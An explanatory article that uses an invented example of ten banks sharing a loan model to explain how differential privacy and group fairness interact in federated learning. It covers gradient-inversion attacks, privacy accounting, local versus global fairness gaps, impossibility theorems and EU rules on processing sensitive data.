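# Combining differential privacy and group fairness in federated learning

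## Federated learning, differential privacy and group fairness

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records that stay with many holders. Each holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the copies. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Group fairness criteria require a model to treat demographic groups alike in some measurable respect, such as the share of applicants it approves. A lender or a hospital may need all three because its records are confidential and the model informs decisions about people.

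Ten banks can serve as the example. They want a shared model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, and none of them may hand its customer records to the others. Together they hold 100,000 past loans, of which the largest bank has 40,000 and the smallest 2,000. The sensitive attribute, meaning the characteristic that defines the groups the model must treat alike, is age band: under 30, or 30 and over. The banks' customers differ in this respect. The smallest bank lends through a phone app and nearly half its borrowers are under 30, while at the largest bank about one in ten is. (The banks and all their figures are invented.)

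### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) proposed the standard training procedure, federated averaging, for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server sends the current model parameters $w_t$ to the participating clients. The server picks a random fraction of the clients when they are thousands of phones, but ten banks can all take part in every round.

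Bank $k$ then splits its $n_k$ records into batches. For each batch $b$ it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the prediction error fastest, and moves the parameters a little the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After one or more passes over its records the bank sends its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ back. The server averages what it receives, weighting each bank by its share of the $n$ records:

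$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The next round starts from this average, so every client begins with the same parameters, which matters for averaging. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starts, the result performed badly. When both networks started from the same parameters, their average did better on the full dataset than either network alone. In the simplest variant, each client takes a single gradient step per round and can send the gradient itself instead of updated parameters. Longer local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their tests.

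In the average, the largest bank's parameters have a weight of 0.40 and the smallest bank's have a weight of 0.02. The smallest bank, which has the highest share of young borrowers, therefore has little effect on the shared model. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, warn that this weighting can leave protected groups under-represented when the clients with the most data do not resemble the wider population.

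### What an update gives away

No record leaves a bank during this procedure, but the updates are functions of the records, and sometimes very simple ones. McMahan and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that if a phone sends the gradient for a model whose inputs are words, the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the owner typed. Neural networks leak in a similar way. If one applicant with features $x$ activates a neuron in the first layer, that applicant's gradient for the neuron's weights is $c\,x$ for some number $c$, and the gradient for its bias term is $c$. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, the complete record.

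With many applicants in the batch, the same division gives a weighted mixture of their records, which an attacker has to separate. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) does this by guessing. It assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives. The attack starts from random dummy records, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the real one. It repeats this from many starting points and pools the results. On four datasets, including a standard set of German credit applicants, it recovered between 70.8% and 84.9% of the client's data from batches of 32 records.

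On US census records, the attack got 79.3% of the entries right, while guesses drawn from the known frequency of each feature got 58.0%. The attacker can also tell which entries are likely to be right, because correct entries tend to come out the same each time the attack is repeated. In batches of 128, the most consistent quarter of the entries was right more than 90% of the time. Categorical features were easier to recover than continuous ones, which is a problem here because sensitive attributes are mostly categorical. Longer local training did not stop the attack, which still got 72.8% of the entries right with 32 records and ten passes over them before upload.

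A dishonest server can reconstruct records much more effectively. In *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the server chooses the parameters it sends out so that neighbouring neurons activate at slightly different thresholds. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from the next leaves only the contribution of records that fall between the two thresholds. The server narrows these intervals round by round, and an algebraic test certifies when an interval holds a single record, which the division above then recovers exactly. On income data, this attack extracted all 2,048 of a client's records within 11 rounds, with no false reconstructions. Even without manipulating the parameters, an attacker can combine information leaked over several rounds. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews this line of work.

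Some models are less exposed to these attacks. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-optimised vision models, even from a batch of one. That result concerns images and large architectures, whereas loan models are usually small networks or regressions on tabular data. Of these, regressions seem safer. The attack of Vero and colleagues scored 44.5% against a logistic regression, which is worse than random guessing. Diana and colleagues attacked a three-layer network. In their main experiment, each client sent one gradient computed over all its data, without protective noise. Ten banks sharing a logistic regression probably run a much smaller risk from the known attacks than ten banks sharing a neural network, but their regulators will want stronger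 evidence than the failure of one attack.

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data, can also do harm without recovering the full record. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) notes that knowing someone's file helped train a model for a particular disease reveals the diagnosis. This attack can target the finished model, so secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' uploads, solves only part of the problem.

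Adding random noise to the updates helps against all of these attacks. When Vero and colleagues added a small amount to the gradients, their attack did no better than random guessing (58.0%), and the trained model's accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%. But they did not cap the size of the gradients, so the noise does not guarantee protection against a better attack.

### Differential privacy

To get a guarantee, one first needs to state what the noise must achieve. Call two datasets adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they otherwise agree. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of adjacent datasets $d$ and $d'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

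$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

The pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is the privacy budget, and smaller values give more privacy. Suppose Ana has a loan at one of the ten banks, and some tell-tale pattern would appear in the released model with probability 10% if her record were missing. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including her record can raise that probability to at most 27.2% plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maximum is 11.1% plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the probability of this pattern. $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the plain $\varepsilon$ guarantee fails, and Abadi, McMahan and colleagues recommend keeping it below one divided by the number of records in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

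The inequality holds whatever else the attacker knows about Ana. It does not stop anyone from using the model to draw conclusions that would hold without her record, such as that borrowers under 30 default more often. Designers have to choose between protecting a single loan record, as here, and protecting a bank's whole contribution, which is stricter.

Abadi and colleagues gave the usual recipe for training under such a guarantee. It begins with clipping, because a single unusual record can produce a gradient of any length. For a clipping bound $C$, each record's gradient $g$ becomes

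$$\frac{g}{\max(1, \|g\|_2 / C)}$$

With $C = 1$, clipping scales a gradient of length 5 down to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged. Adding or removing one record then changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most $C$, which is called the sum's sensitivity. The procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum, divides by the number of records in the batch and takes the gradient step as usual.

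Training repeats this many times on the same people's records, and the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest composition rule adds the epsilons, so $k$ releases at $\varepsilon$ each have a total privacy loss of at most $k\varepsilon$. This bound is valid but loose, because the worst cases of many independent noise draws seldom coincide.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, offer a tidier unit of account. They look at the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed output with a given record and its probability without it. Their condition, zero-concentrated differential privacy, requires that for every $\alpha > 1$ the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the two output distributions be at most $\rho\alpha$. Roughly, the privacy loss then behaves like a normal variable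 with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. The number $\rho$ is the privacy charge of the release. Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ on a quantity with sensitivity $\Delta$ costs

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2 s^2}$$

so at sensitivity 1 a charge of $\rho$ pays for noise of variance $1/(2\rho)$. Charges simply add up over releases. Any further calculation on numbers already released is free, as long as it does not touch the records again. A step that satisfies plain $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, with $\delta = 0$, goes into the same account at a charge of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. At the end, the total converts back into a privacy budget, for any $\delta$ one cares to name:

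$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Say the ten banks train for 100 rounds, with one noisy release per round, a charge of 0.001 each and a clipping bound of 1. The noise variance is $1/(2 \times 0.001) = 500$, a standard deviation of about 22. The total charge is 0.1. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the logarithm is 13.8 and

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 + 2\sqrt{0.1 \times 13.8} \approx 2.45$$

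Converting each round to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ separately and adding the results would have given an $\varepsilon$ of about 23.6 and a $\delta$ a hundred times larger for the same noise. Another 100 rounds with the same privacy loss per round would raise $\varepsilon$ to 3.52, well short of double. The effect of noise with a standard deviation of 22 depends on how many records it is averaged over. It is about 0.0002 per coordinate over all 100,000 records but 0.011 over the smallest bank's 2,000, so it matters who adds the noise and to which sum.

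The arithmetic above ignores random sampling, which reduces the privacy loss when each step uses only a few of the records. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the data, with noise at four times the clipping bound. Their accounting method gives an $\varepsilon$ of 1.26, while an older composition theorem gives 9.34. Reported values of $\varepsilon$ are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each was calculated.

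### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Measures of group fairness compare rates. Write $A$ for the sensitive attribute, $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a positive prediction (approve the loan) and $Y = 1$ for a positive outcome (the applicant repays). Demographic parity, which Salazar and colleagues call statistical parity, requires that groups receive positive predictions at equal rates:

$$\Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0] = \Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1]$$

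Equalised odds requires equal rates among people with the same outcome, for both outcomes:

$$\Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y] = \Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y], \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

With $y = 1$ this compares true positive rates, the share of good payers who get a loan. With $y = 0$ it compares false positive rates, the share of defaulters who get one. In practice nobody demands exact equality. The designer sets a fairness tolerance, the largest gap they will accept, and asks whether the model stays within it. Here are the shared model's decisions on 12,000 test applicants from all ten banks:

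| Age band | Applicants | Approved | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would default | Of these, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and over | 10,000 | 6,900 | 7,000 | 6,300 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Under 30 | 2,000 | 1,120 | 1,200 | 960 | 800 | 160 |

The model approves 69% of the older applicants and 56% of the younger ones, so the demographic parity gap is 13 percentage points. The true positive rates are 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 points, and the false positive rate is 20% for both groups. The model fails under both definitions with a tolerance of 5 points.

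Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. If the banks raised the true positive rate for younger applicants to 90% and changed nothing else, equalised odds would hold exactly, but the model would approve only 1,240 of the 2,000 younger applicants, or 62%. The approval rates would still differ by 7 points because 70% of older applicants repay, compared with 60% of younger ones. As long as those repayment rates differ, a model can satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity only if it approves good payers and defaulters equally often, which makes it useless for lending.

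The choice of definition depends partly on what the lender owes its applicants. Critics of demographic parity object that it ignores individual merit. Salazar and colleagues report that its defenders value it where the aim is equal representation or the repair of systemic bias. Equalised odds takes merit into account but relies on recorded outcomes, and a bank never observes whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Chen and colleagues add that, under either definition, equal rates between groups do not guarantee fair treatment for individuals or for subgroups, such as young women in one region.

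### Fairness between groups and fairness between clients

Most federated learning papers on "fairness" are not about group fairness. Salazar and colleagues searched titles for the term and found 231 works, of which only 48, counted up to March 2025, dealt specifically with group fairness. Others concern how the server selects clients or rewards them for contributing, and a prominent line of work concerns equal performance across clients. *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), for instance, defines one model as fairer than another if its test performance is more uniform across the network. For the ten banks, this would mean that the model predicts about as well at the smallest bank as at the largest.

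Fairness between clients is reasonable to want, and a small bank might refuse to join without it, but it is compatible with any amount of group unfairness. Suppose every bank had the same mix of customers, with exactly a tenth of the applicants in the table. The model would then be correct for about 85.8% of applicants at every bank, which is perfect fairness between clients, but every bank would approve younger applicants 13 percentage points less often than older ones. Conversely, a model might approve both age bands equally often overall but make far more mistakes at the phone-app bank.

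The two notions are more closely related when clients and groups overlap. If one bank served only people under 30, its accuracy would also be the accuracy for part of that group. Even then, equal accuracy across banks would not ensure equal approval rates across groups. A bank normally has customers from both groups, so the gap between the groups at one bank can differ from the gap among all banks' customers combined.

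### Where the two guarantees conflict

Finding or closing a gap of 13 points requires knowing how often the model approves each group, but in federated learning the server sees neither the records nor the sensitive attributes. The clients can send it group statistics. Differential privacy permits this because an approval rate among thousands of people reveals little about any one of them, but the statistics must carry noise, and the noise is as large for a small group as for a large one. A count released at a privacy loss of 0.005 carries noise with a standard deviation of 10. For 4,000 older applicants, this adds a typical error of a quarter of a percentage point to the approval rate. For 40 younger applicants at a small bank, the error is 25 points, about twice the gap the banks are looking for. Gary Howarth, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, adds that small groups tend to stand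 out more in data, so protecting them may take more noise. Slides presenting NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list the bigger impact on small groups as a hazard that can create or amplify systemic bias, and *Differential Privacy's Trade-Offs Matter for Policy Use* (Hullman and Nanayakkara, 2025) relays the concern that this impact distorts assessments of equity. Chen and colleagues report that the noise added during training also often reduces accuracy more for disadvantaged groups than for others.

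## Choosing what to protect and which group gap to limit

The amount of noise the ten banks must add depends on what they promise to hide and from whom. They also have to decide whether to compare age bands within each bank or across all ten. Both decisions come before tuning, because an $\varepsilon$ of 2.45 or a gap of 5 points can mean very different things depending on what the banks chose.

### One record, one client or one attribute

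Differential privacy protects whatever may differ between two adjacent datasets, which is one loan under record-level protection. *PUFFLE* (Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues, 2024), a method that trains with noise and a fairness penalty at once, uses this unit. It suits banks, whose customers need protecting, but it protects each loan rather than each customer. Suppose Ana has three loans at the same bank. Removing all three can change the sum of clipped gradients by $3C$ instead of $C$, and the privacy charge grows with the square of the sensitivity. Over the 100 rounds of the earlier example, her total charge is 0.9 instead of 0.1, so her $\varepsilon$ is 7.95 while the banks report 2.45. A bank can avoid this by clipping each customer's combined gradient instead of each loan's.

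The reported $\varepsilon$ also depends on how adjacent datasets are defined. In the calculations so far, they differ by one added or removed record. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) defines them as differing in one entry, which for datasets of a fixed size means replacing one record with another. A replacement removes one clipped gradient from the sum and adds another, so the sum can change by up to $2C$. With the same noise, the reported $\varepsilon$ rises from 2.45 to 5.10.

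Client-level protection covers everything a client holds. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending*, Kiani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) use this protection by having each client clip its whole update and adding noise to hide whether that client took part in the round. This suits phones, because each client is one person. With ten banks, it mostly hides whether a particular bank joined, which nobody needs hidden, and the noise required is prohibitive. At the same noise level as before, a standard deviation of about 22 at a clipping bound of 1, the noise in a plain average over ten updates has a standard deviation of 2.2 per coordinate, more than twice the length of the largest update that clipping allows. Over 10,000 phones, it is only 0.002.

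At the other extreme, a designer can protect the sensitive attribute alone. *FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which clients train against a fairness auditor at the server, defines datasets as adjacent if they differ only in sensitive attributes. It uses randomised response, which reports the true attribute with a known probability and a false one otherwise. The adjacency definition gives no guarantee for income, repayment history or any other feature, or for the fact that Ana is in the dataset. It would not prevent someone from recovering those features with an attack like that of Vero and colleagues, who reconstructed records from gradients. The protection also depends on which columns the designer calls sensitive. Sun and colleagues list age as an example of a non-sensitive feature, but age defines the groups for the ten banks.

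Even the protected attribute may be easy to guess from a person's other features, and attribute-level protection doesn't prevent this. Suppose Ana's other features (a first job, a student loan, an account opened last year) make it 90% likely that she is under 30. Attribute-level protection with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ limits how far her own age entry can shift those odds, so an attacker who sees the release will put the probability between 89.1% and 90.9%.

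Attribute-only protection makes sense if the attribute is the only data the learner should not have. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) is motivated by such cases, where rules restrict or forbid even collecting a characteristic such as race. An example would be a lender that lawfully holds the loan files but gets ethnicity from a third party. Attribute-only protection doesn't suit the ten banks, which are federating because their loan files are confidential. They need at least record-level protection, and preferably protection for each customer.

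### Who adds the noise

The privacy guarantee for a given $\varepsilon$ also applies only against particular observers. Suppose each bank sends the sum of its clipped gradients once per round. If all ten banks trust the server, they can send exact sums and let the server add the noise once. Corbucci and colleagues describe this central model as requiring the most trust and giving the most accurate results. It gives no protection against the server.

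The banks can instead add the noise themselves. In the distributed scheme that Kiani and colleagues use, each of $N$ clients adds Gaussian noise with $1/N$ of the required variance, so the sum has the full variance. A single upload carries only its own share of the noise, so it is less protected from the server than the sum is from everyone else. Kiani and colleagues accept this because they assume a trusted server and are concerned about curious clients. Secure aggregation removes this weakness by having clients mask their uploads with masks that cancel only in the sum. However, it adds no noise, and an exact sum can still reveal a lot about an unusual record.

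Finally, every bank can add enough noise to protect its records without help from anyone. Corbucci and colleagues do this and call it local differential privacy. Xue and Yu call a very similar arrangement federated differential privacy, and give each site $s$ its own budget $(\varepsilon_s, \delta_s)$. Elsewhere, "local" often means that people randomise their own data before anybody sees it, but here Ana's bank still sees her loan file.

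For the ten banks, with 100 rounds, a clipping bound of 1, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and protection for one record, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of the noise in the sum | $\varepsilon$ against the server | $\varepsilon$ against another bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server adds the noise | 22 | no guarantee | 2.45 |
| Each bank adds a tenth of the variance | 22 | 8.43 | 2.59 |
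| The same, under secure aggregation | 22 | 2.45 | 2.59 |
| Each bank adds the full noise | 71 | 2.45 | 0.79 |

The last column assumes that a bank sees only the sum and can subtract the noise it added itself, so when the banks share the work of adding noise, their $\varepsilon$ against one another is 2.59 rather than 2.45. An $\varepsilon$ of 2.45 is accurate for all four arrangements, but it is incomplete unless it is reported with the party it protects against.

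Secure aggregation looks like the best option here, but its protection depends on the other banks' behaviour. If nine banks pooled what they know, they could subtract all the noise except the tenth bank's own share, and the $\varepsilon$ for its customers would return to 8.43. If three banks dropped out of every round and nobody replaced their noise, the $\varepsilon$ against the server would rise from 2.45 to 2.95. Neither problem weakens a bank's guarantee when every bank adds the full noise, but the noise is then larger by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, about 3.2 for ten banks and 100 for 10,000 phones. Ten banks with 100,000 records between them can probably tolerate the extra noise in training, but it is harder to tolerate in the statistics on small groups that fairness requires.

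With per-site budgets, Ana's privacy loss adds up across banks. If she borrows from two banks that each offer a total charge of 0.1, her combined charge is 0.2 and her $\varepsilon$ is 3.52, even though each bank has stayed within its budget.

### Local and global gaps

The banks next choose whether to measure the gap between age bands locally or globally. A local gap compares the groups within one client's data, while the global gap compares them across all clients' pooled data, and the two can be completely different.

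Take two banks of equal size, North Bank and South Bank. People under 30 make up 90% of North Bank's applicants and 10% of South Bank's. North Bank approves 80% of applicants in both age bands, and South Bank approves 20% in both. Neither bank has a local gap. Across the two banks, however, the approval rate for applicants under 30 is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

and for older applicants it is

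$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

The global gap is 0.48, but a server that averaged the banks' local gaps would get zero. The server needs each bank's counts of applicants and approvals by age band to compute the global gap.

A little algebra shows where the 0.48 comes from. Write $r_{s,a}$ for bank $s$'s approval rate in group $a$, and $p_{s|a}$ for the share of group $a$ that applies at bank $s$. Then

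$$\text{global gap} = \sum_s p_{s|1}\,(r_{s,1} - r_{s,0}) + \sum_s (p_{s|1} - p_{s|0})\, r_{s,0}$$

The first sum averages the local gaps. The second is positive if group 1 tends to apply at banks with high approval rates, whatever the local gaps are. In the example, the second sum accounts for the whole gap.

The global gap can also be zero when the gap within each bank is large. If one bank approved every man and no women, another approved every woman and no men, and both had the same number of male applicants and the same number of female applicants, men and women would have equal approval rates overall. The first bank would still reject every woman who applied.

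*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) cites the argument that local fairness matters because clients use the finished model locally, so that is where it affects people. A bank is also responsible for its own decisions, not a competitor's. But a regulator checking whether young people can get credit is unlikely to be satisfied with a global gap of 48 points, even if both local gaps are zero. It seems sensible to measure both the local and global gaps and set a tolerance for each, if a model can meet them.

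### When a model can close both gaps

Hamman and Dutta use mutual information to work out when that is possible. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another, and is zero when the two are independent. Their global disparity is $I(A; \hat{Y})$, the information that a prediction $\hat{Y}$ gives about the sensitive attribute $A$. Their local disparity is $I(A; \hat{Y} \mid S)$, the information $\hat{Y}$ gives about $A$ when the person's client $S$ is already known, averaged over clients in proportion to their size. Local disparity is zero exactly when the groups have equal positive rates at every client.

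They split both quantities into parts:

$$I(A; \hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}$$

$$I(A; \hat{Y} \mid S) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

Unique disparity appears in both local and global disparity. A model that approves all men and no women has one bit of unique disparity if every client has equal numbers of men and women. Redundant disparity is information about the group that the prediction and the client's identity both carry. Hamman and Dutta's example is a model that approves everyone at a client with 90% men and nobody at a client with 90% women, which gives a local disparity of zero and a global disparity of 0.53 bits. North Bank and South Bank are a milder case, with 0.17 bits. Masked disparity is visible only to someone who knows both the prediction and the client, as when one bank approves only men and the other only women.

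The unique part is the minimum of $I(A; \hat{Y} \mid S)$ over all joint distributions that preserve the observed relations between attribute and prediction and between attribute and client. Subtraction gives the other two parts.

So closing every local gap also closes the global gap if and only if there is no redundant disparity. An equal mix of groups at every client guarantees that there is none. A globally fair model is also fair at every client only if there is no masked disparity. The banks can't change who their customers are, so when the mixes differ they have to adjust the approval rates. For North Bank and South Bank, the local and global gaps can both be zero only if the two banks approve the same share of applicants. With ten banks, approval rates can differ as long as they are unrelated to where each age band applies.

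This can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose that, in both age bands, 80% of North Bank's applicants and 20% of South Bank's would repay, so that the approval rates of 80% and 20% came from a perfect model. Closing only the global gap reduces the best possible accuracy from 100% to 76%. Closing the local gaps as well reduces it to 70%, because both banks must then have the same approval rate, which means refusing applicants who would repay at North Bank or lending to defaulters at South Bank. If the local gaps stay at zero, each percentage point of global gap allowed raises the best possible accuracy by about 0.6 points, so a tolerance of 5 points allows 73%.

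Hamman and Dutta turn this calculation into a convex optimisation problem that finds the lowest error any model could have, given limits on both disparities. It needs only the counts of each group and outcome at each client. On synthetic data with a 90/10 split between two clients, no model can exceed 64% accuracy with both disparities at zero. This limit is optimistic because the calculation allows predictions as accurate as if the outcomes were already known. The calculation is worth running before training, although differential privacy would add noise to the counts.

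Their experiments are a warning against leaving fairness to each client. Hamman and Dutta trained models by federated averaging on US census data, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute and two clients. They then added a demographic parity penalty at each client, using only that client's data:

| How the data were split | Local disparity, before and after | Global disparity, before and after |
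|---|---|---|
| Same mix of men and women at both clients | 0.0359 → 0.0062 | 0.0359 → 0.0062 |
| Women mostly at one client, men at the other | 0.0014 → 0.0110 | 0.0431 → 0.0626 |
| High earners mostly men at one client and women at the other | 0.1761 → 0.0935 | 0.0317 → 0.0418 |

When clients had equal mixes of men and women, the penalty reduced both local and global disparity. When men and women were concentrated at different clients, it increased both. In the remaining case, it roughly halved local disparity but increased global disparity. These results come from one dataset and one penalty strength, with deliberately extreme splits. When Hamman and Dutta spread the data over ten clients with milder differences, the local and global totals were almost equal.

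A disparity that is small in bits can still accompany a large gap between groups. Hamman and Dutta prove that the demographic parity gap is at most $\sqrt{0.5\, I}\,/\,(2\alpha(1-\alpha))$, where $I$ is the global disparity and $\alpha$ is one group's share of the population. Women are a third of the dataset, so a global disparity of 0.0359 bits is compatible with a gap of up to 30 percentage points. A bank setting a tolerance should state it as a difference in rates, and use the disparity in bits to diagnose where that difference comes from.

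### Clients with only one group

A bank with no applicants under 30 has no approval rate for them, so its local gap is undefined. The information measure gives it a value of zero, because an attribute that never varies can't be correlated with anything. Such a bank can still widen the global gap. Suppose a bank with 1,000 applicants, all 30 or over, joins the ten banks and approves all 1,000. In the earlier table of test decisions, the older group's approval rate would rise from 69% to 71.8% and the global gap would widen from 13 to 15.8 points, while the local gaps at the original ten banks would stay the same.

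Hamman and Dutta report a similar case. They split data that was one-third women between two equal-sized clients and varied the share of women at one of them. When both clients had the same share, local and global disparity were both 0.0340 bits. When one client was 66% women and the other had almost none, local disparity fell to 0.0185 bits, but global disparity hardly changed, at 0.0325. Someone measuring only local disparity would conclude that the model had become almost twice as fair.

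The remedy is to leave clients with only one group out of any local target and include them in the global one. They can still report, with noise added, how many applicants they have and how many the model approves. Such a client can't compute a fairness penalty from its own data alone because it has no second group to compare, so it must also learn how the other group fares elsewhere. In Corbucci and colleagues' method, clients share noisy group statistics, and a client that can't compute a gap from its own data uses the shared ones. The same remedy applies to a client with only three young applicants, whose local gap can be computed but is mostly due to chance.

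When the clients are phones, each client is one person with one age, so only the global gap remains. Salazar and colleagues caution against assuming that a client always belongs to a single group, which is false for banks and hospitals.

### Why the tolerance cannot be zero

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that a group gap of exactly zero is incompatible with differential privacy for any useful classifier. Their result concerns pure differential privacy ($\delta = 0$) and equal error rates between groups. As later papers usually state it, no learning algorithm can satisfy pure differential privacy, always produce equal true positive rates and be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer.

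The learner has the advantage of knowing the whole population distribution, so it has no sampling error. Two populations are adjacent if they differ by a small amount of probability mass. Suppose the learner sometimes outputs a classifier $h$ that is exactly fair on population $D$. Under pure differential privacy, $h$ must also be a possible output on every adjacent population. If it had probability zero on one of them, then $\Pr[M(D) = h] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0$, and $h$ would be impossible on $D$ too. But shifting a little mass should be enough to produce an adjacent population on which $h$ is unfair. The learner would then sometimes output an unfair classifier there, which violates its guarantee.

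The original proof seems to contain a mistake at that last step. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal points out that both groups' true positive rates equal 1 in the altered population that Cummings and colleagues constructed, so $h$ is still fair. He believes the claim is true anyway, and proves a stronger one using a different argument.

Agarwal's proof links any two populations by a finite chain of adjacent ones. If the learner can output $h$ on one population, it can output $h$ at every link, and so on every population. A learner that guarantees fairness can therefore output only classifiers that are fair on all populations. But if $h$ is not constant, there are two people in different groups whom it treats differently, say a 45-year-old it approves and a 24-year-old it refuses. In a town where every applicant is a copy of one or the other, the approval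 gap between the groups is 100 points. Agarwal extends the construction to equalised odds by giving each kind of applicant a small chance of the opposite outcome.

A gap of 100 points exceeds any useful tolerance, so relaxing exact fairness to approximate fairness does not avoid the theorem by itself. The theorem rules out guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points, just as it rules out guaranteeing a gap of zero. The guarantee has to be weakened in some other way.

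One option is to require an approximately fair model with high probability instead of always. Cummings and colleagues showed that a private learner can achieve this and gave an efficient algorithm. This is possible because each changed record in Agarwal's chain can reduce the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and the learner outputs a particular classifier half the time on one dataset. Pure differential privacy requires that this classifier remain possible on a dataset that differs in 1,000 records, even if it is unfair there, but its probability can be below $10^{-430}$.

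Another option is to allow a positive $\delta$, which breaks the chain. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the definition allows an algorithm to return a particular classifier half the time on one dataset and never on another that differs in 14 records. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) uses this to explain why the two algorithms of Jagielski and colleagues, which satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy and approximate equalised odds, do not contradict the impossibility result. Gaussian noise always comes with a positive $\delta$, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the ten banks.

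Agarwal also leaves open what happens if the learner only has to work on realistic populations, which would exclude his example of a town with two kinds of people. His result is also limited to classifiers. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) finds conditions under which perfect fairness and privacy are compatible when the task is to select people from a pool of applicants.

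None of these workarounds removes the conflict. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) uses a positive $\delta$ throughout and measures unfairness as the difference between a minority group's accuracy and overall accuracy. It proves lower bounds on that difference for accurate private learners, and shows that under very strict privacy a learner can be fair only by giving up accuracy. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* reports trade-offs that appear only when fairness, accuracy and privacy are all required, though they are milder if the model may use group membership when making decisions.

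*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) constructs populations on which requiring exactly equal true positive rates reduces accuracy to that of a constant classifier, even without privacy. The ten banks also could not verify a gap of zero, because their measurements have sampling error. With 10,000 older and 2,000 younger test applicants, the measured gap of 13 points has a 95% margin of about 2.4 points either way, before any privacy noise.

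A workable target for the banks therefore includes a maximum gap and a probability of meeting it, for example a global demographic parity gap of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Xue and Yu give this kind of guarantee, since their classifier meets the chosen limit with high probability. A designer can't promise more under pure differential privacy because of the impossibility theorems. Those theorems describe the worst case and don't predict how much accuracy a real loan model will lose.

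### Using sensitive attributes under EU law

Measuring any of these gaps requires processing the sensitive attribute. Even a noisy count is computed from true records inside the bank. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias.

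The EU has since widened that permission through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and extends this option to other providers and deployers. The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for the strict necessity test to stay (National Law Review).

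All of the conditions must be met, as the law firm DLA Piper stresses. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must restrict re-use of the data, protect it with state-of-the-art security, and delete it once the bias is corrected. Differential privacy may help a bank show that it has limited what leaves its systems, but using it does not exempt the bank from any of these conditions.

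Age and sex are not special categories of data, so the ten banks need only an ordinary legal basis to process age bands. To check for gaps between ethnic groups, they would have to rely on Article 4a. A model that was fair at launch can become unfair as its applicants change, and because of the duty to delete the data, the banks would have to collect ethnicity data again to check.

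## Measuring a group gap through privacy noise

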